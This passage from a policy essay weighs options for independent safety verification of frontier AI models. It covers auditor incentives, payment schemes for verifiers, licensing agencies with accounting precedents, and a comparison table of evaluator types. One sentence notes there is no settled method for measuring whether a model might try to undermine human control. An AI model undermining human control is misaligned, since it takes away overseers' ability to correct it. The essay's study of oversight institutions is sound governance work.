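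The chief objection is that developers would choose the verifier, so verifiers might compete on leniency. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. If an auditor has two clients who pay equal fees, and one will leave for good after a bad report, an honest report costs the auditor half its income. A false report keeps all the income unless someone discovers it, in which case the auditor loses everything. Lying is therefore more profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 50%. An auditor with 200 such clients would lose only 0.5% of its income by being honest, so lying would be more profitable only if the chance of discovery were below 0.5%. Verifiers of frontier models would be closer to the two-client case, while large accounting firms are closer to the 200-client case.

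Governments could pay verifiers for good work, but the results depend on how the payments are structured. *Both Eyes Open* (Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, 2023) models such a market mathematically. In the model, rewarding verifiers only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly, because companies learn to behave when verifiers are watchful, which leaves the verifiers with nothing to catch and little reason to improve. The paper recommends paying verifiers by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. This requires a second competent tester to discover the misses.

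Another objection is that nobody yet knows what to license. In September 2026 Cotra, who works at METR but was giving personal views, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider can confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A licence based on today's methods could give official approval to guesswork. Defenders of licensing could answer that aircraft and drug regulators also started with crude methods, though those regulators had crashes and poisonings to learn from.

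### Who checks the licensing agency

Licensing moves the problem of trust from the tester to the agency that chooses testers. American accounting shows that registered firms can still do inadequate work. After the Enron fraud, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to register and inspect the firms that audit listed companies. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks some audits because they are risky, so the figure overstates the general rate, but finding these failures required a public body to repeat part of the work.

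Auditors also tried to get around the board's inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC after staff improperly obtained lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In July 2025 the SEC's new chairman asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did. An AI licensing agency could face the same pressures from the companies it regulates and from politicians.

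A politician would find it harder to rig a single result through an agency that licenses private verifiers than through a government laboratory. The politician would have to persuade a verifier to lie or threaten its licence, and either could leave evidence. A slower danger is that the agency could approve friendly verifiers and find technical reasons to reject strict ones. Published criteria and a right of appeal to a court would make that harder to hide.

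### How the options compare

The table compares the options on the qualities that a certifier would need.

| | Public institute | Nonprofit | Auditor the developer hires | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | High at UK AISI, with access to classified knowledge | High, in small teams | Strong on records and controls, less proven on dangerous abilities | Depends on the licensing test |
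| Access | Voluntary in Britain and America, compulsory in the EU | Whatever the developer grants | Whatever the contract grants | Could be a legal requirement |
| Independence from companies | No fees, but needs goodwill where access is voluntary | No fees, but needs goodwill | Weak, because the developer pays and can switch | Weak if the developer chooses, better if the agency assigns |
| Independence from politicians | Weak without legal protection | Fairly strong | Fairly strong | Depends on the agency |
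| Openness | Partial, and ministers may limit it | High about its own limits, but the developer can redact | Low, since reports go to the board | Depends on the law |

Public, nonprofit and commercial evaluators differ least in skill. The same small group of specialists moves between developers, nonprofits and governments, and anyone can use UK AISI's software for free. The exception is classified knowledge about weapons, which no private evaluator can obtain without a government's help.

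An evaluator's legal status affects its access to models less than one might expect. METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, while the White House was asking developers to withhold new models from the British government's testers. An American nonprofit therefore had better access to an American model than an allied government did.

The evidence favours nonprofits and public institutes over developer-chosen auditors on independence from companies. Gujarat's factories didn't need to bribe their auditors, nor bond issuers their rating agencies, because they could take their business elsewhere. Nonprofits face a milder version of this pressure, since a developer can refuse the next visit. METR criticised Anthropic's reports in May and November, and its access grew in between, which is some evidence that the pressure has not silenced it. Anthropic could still withdraw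 that access, and a law guaranteeing access for nonprofits would remove that risk.

Nonprofits are also the most independent of politicians, but a government could still ask American developers to shut METR out, as it did with UK AISI, without touching METR's funding. Commercial auditors often sell services to governments, and a firm with large federal contracts might hesitate to embarrass a developer that the president supports.

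Nonprofits and hired auditors differ most in openness. METR's readers know that evidence is missing, roughly what kind it is, and that the conclusion depends on it. Under the accord, the public may not even know that a report exists. An auditor's contract could copy METR's disclosure terms with almost no harm to the company, because the terms reveal only that the company is keeping secrets.
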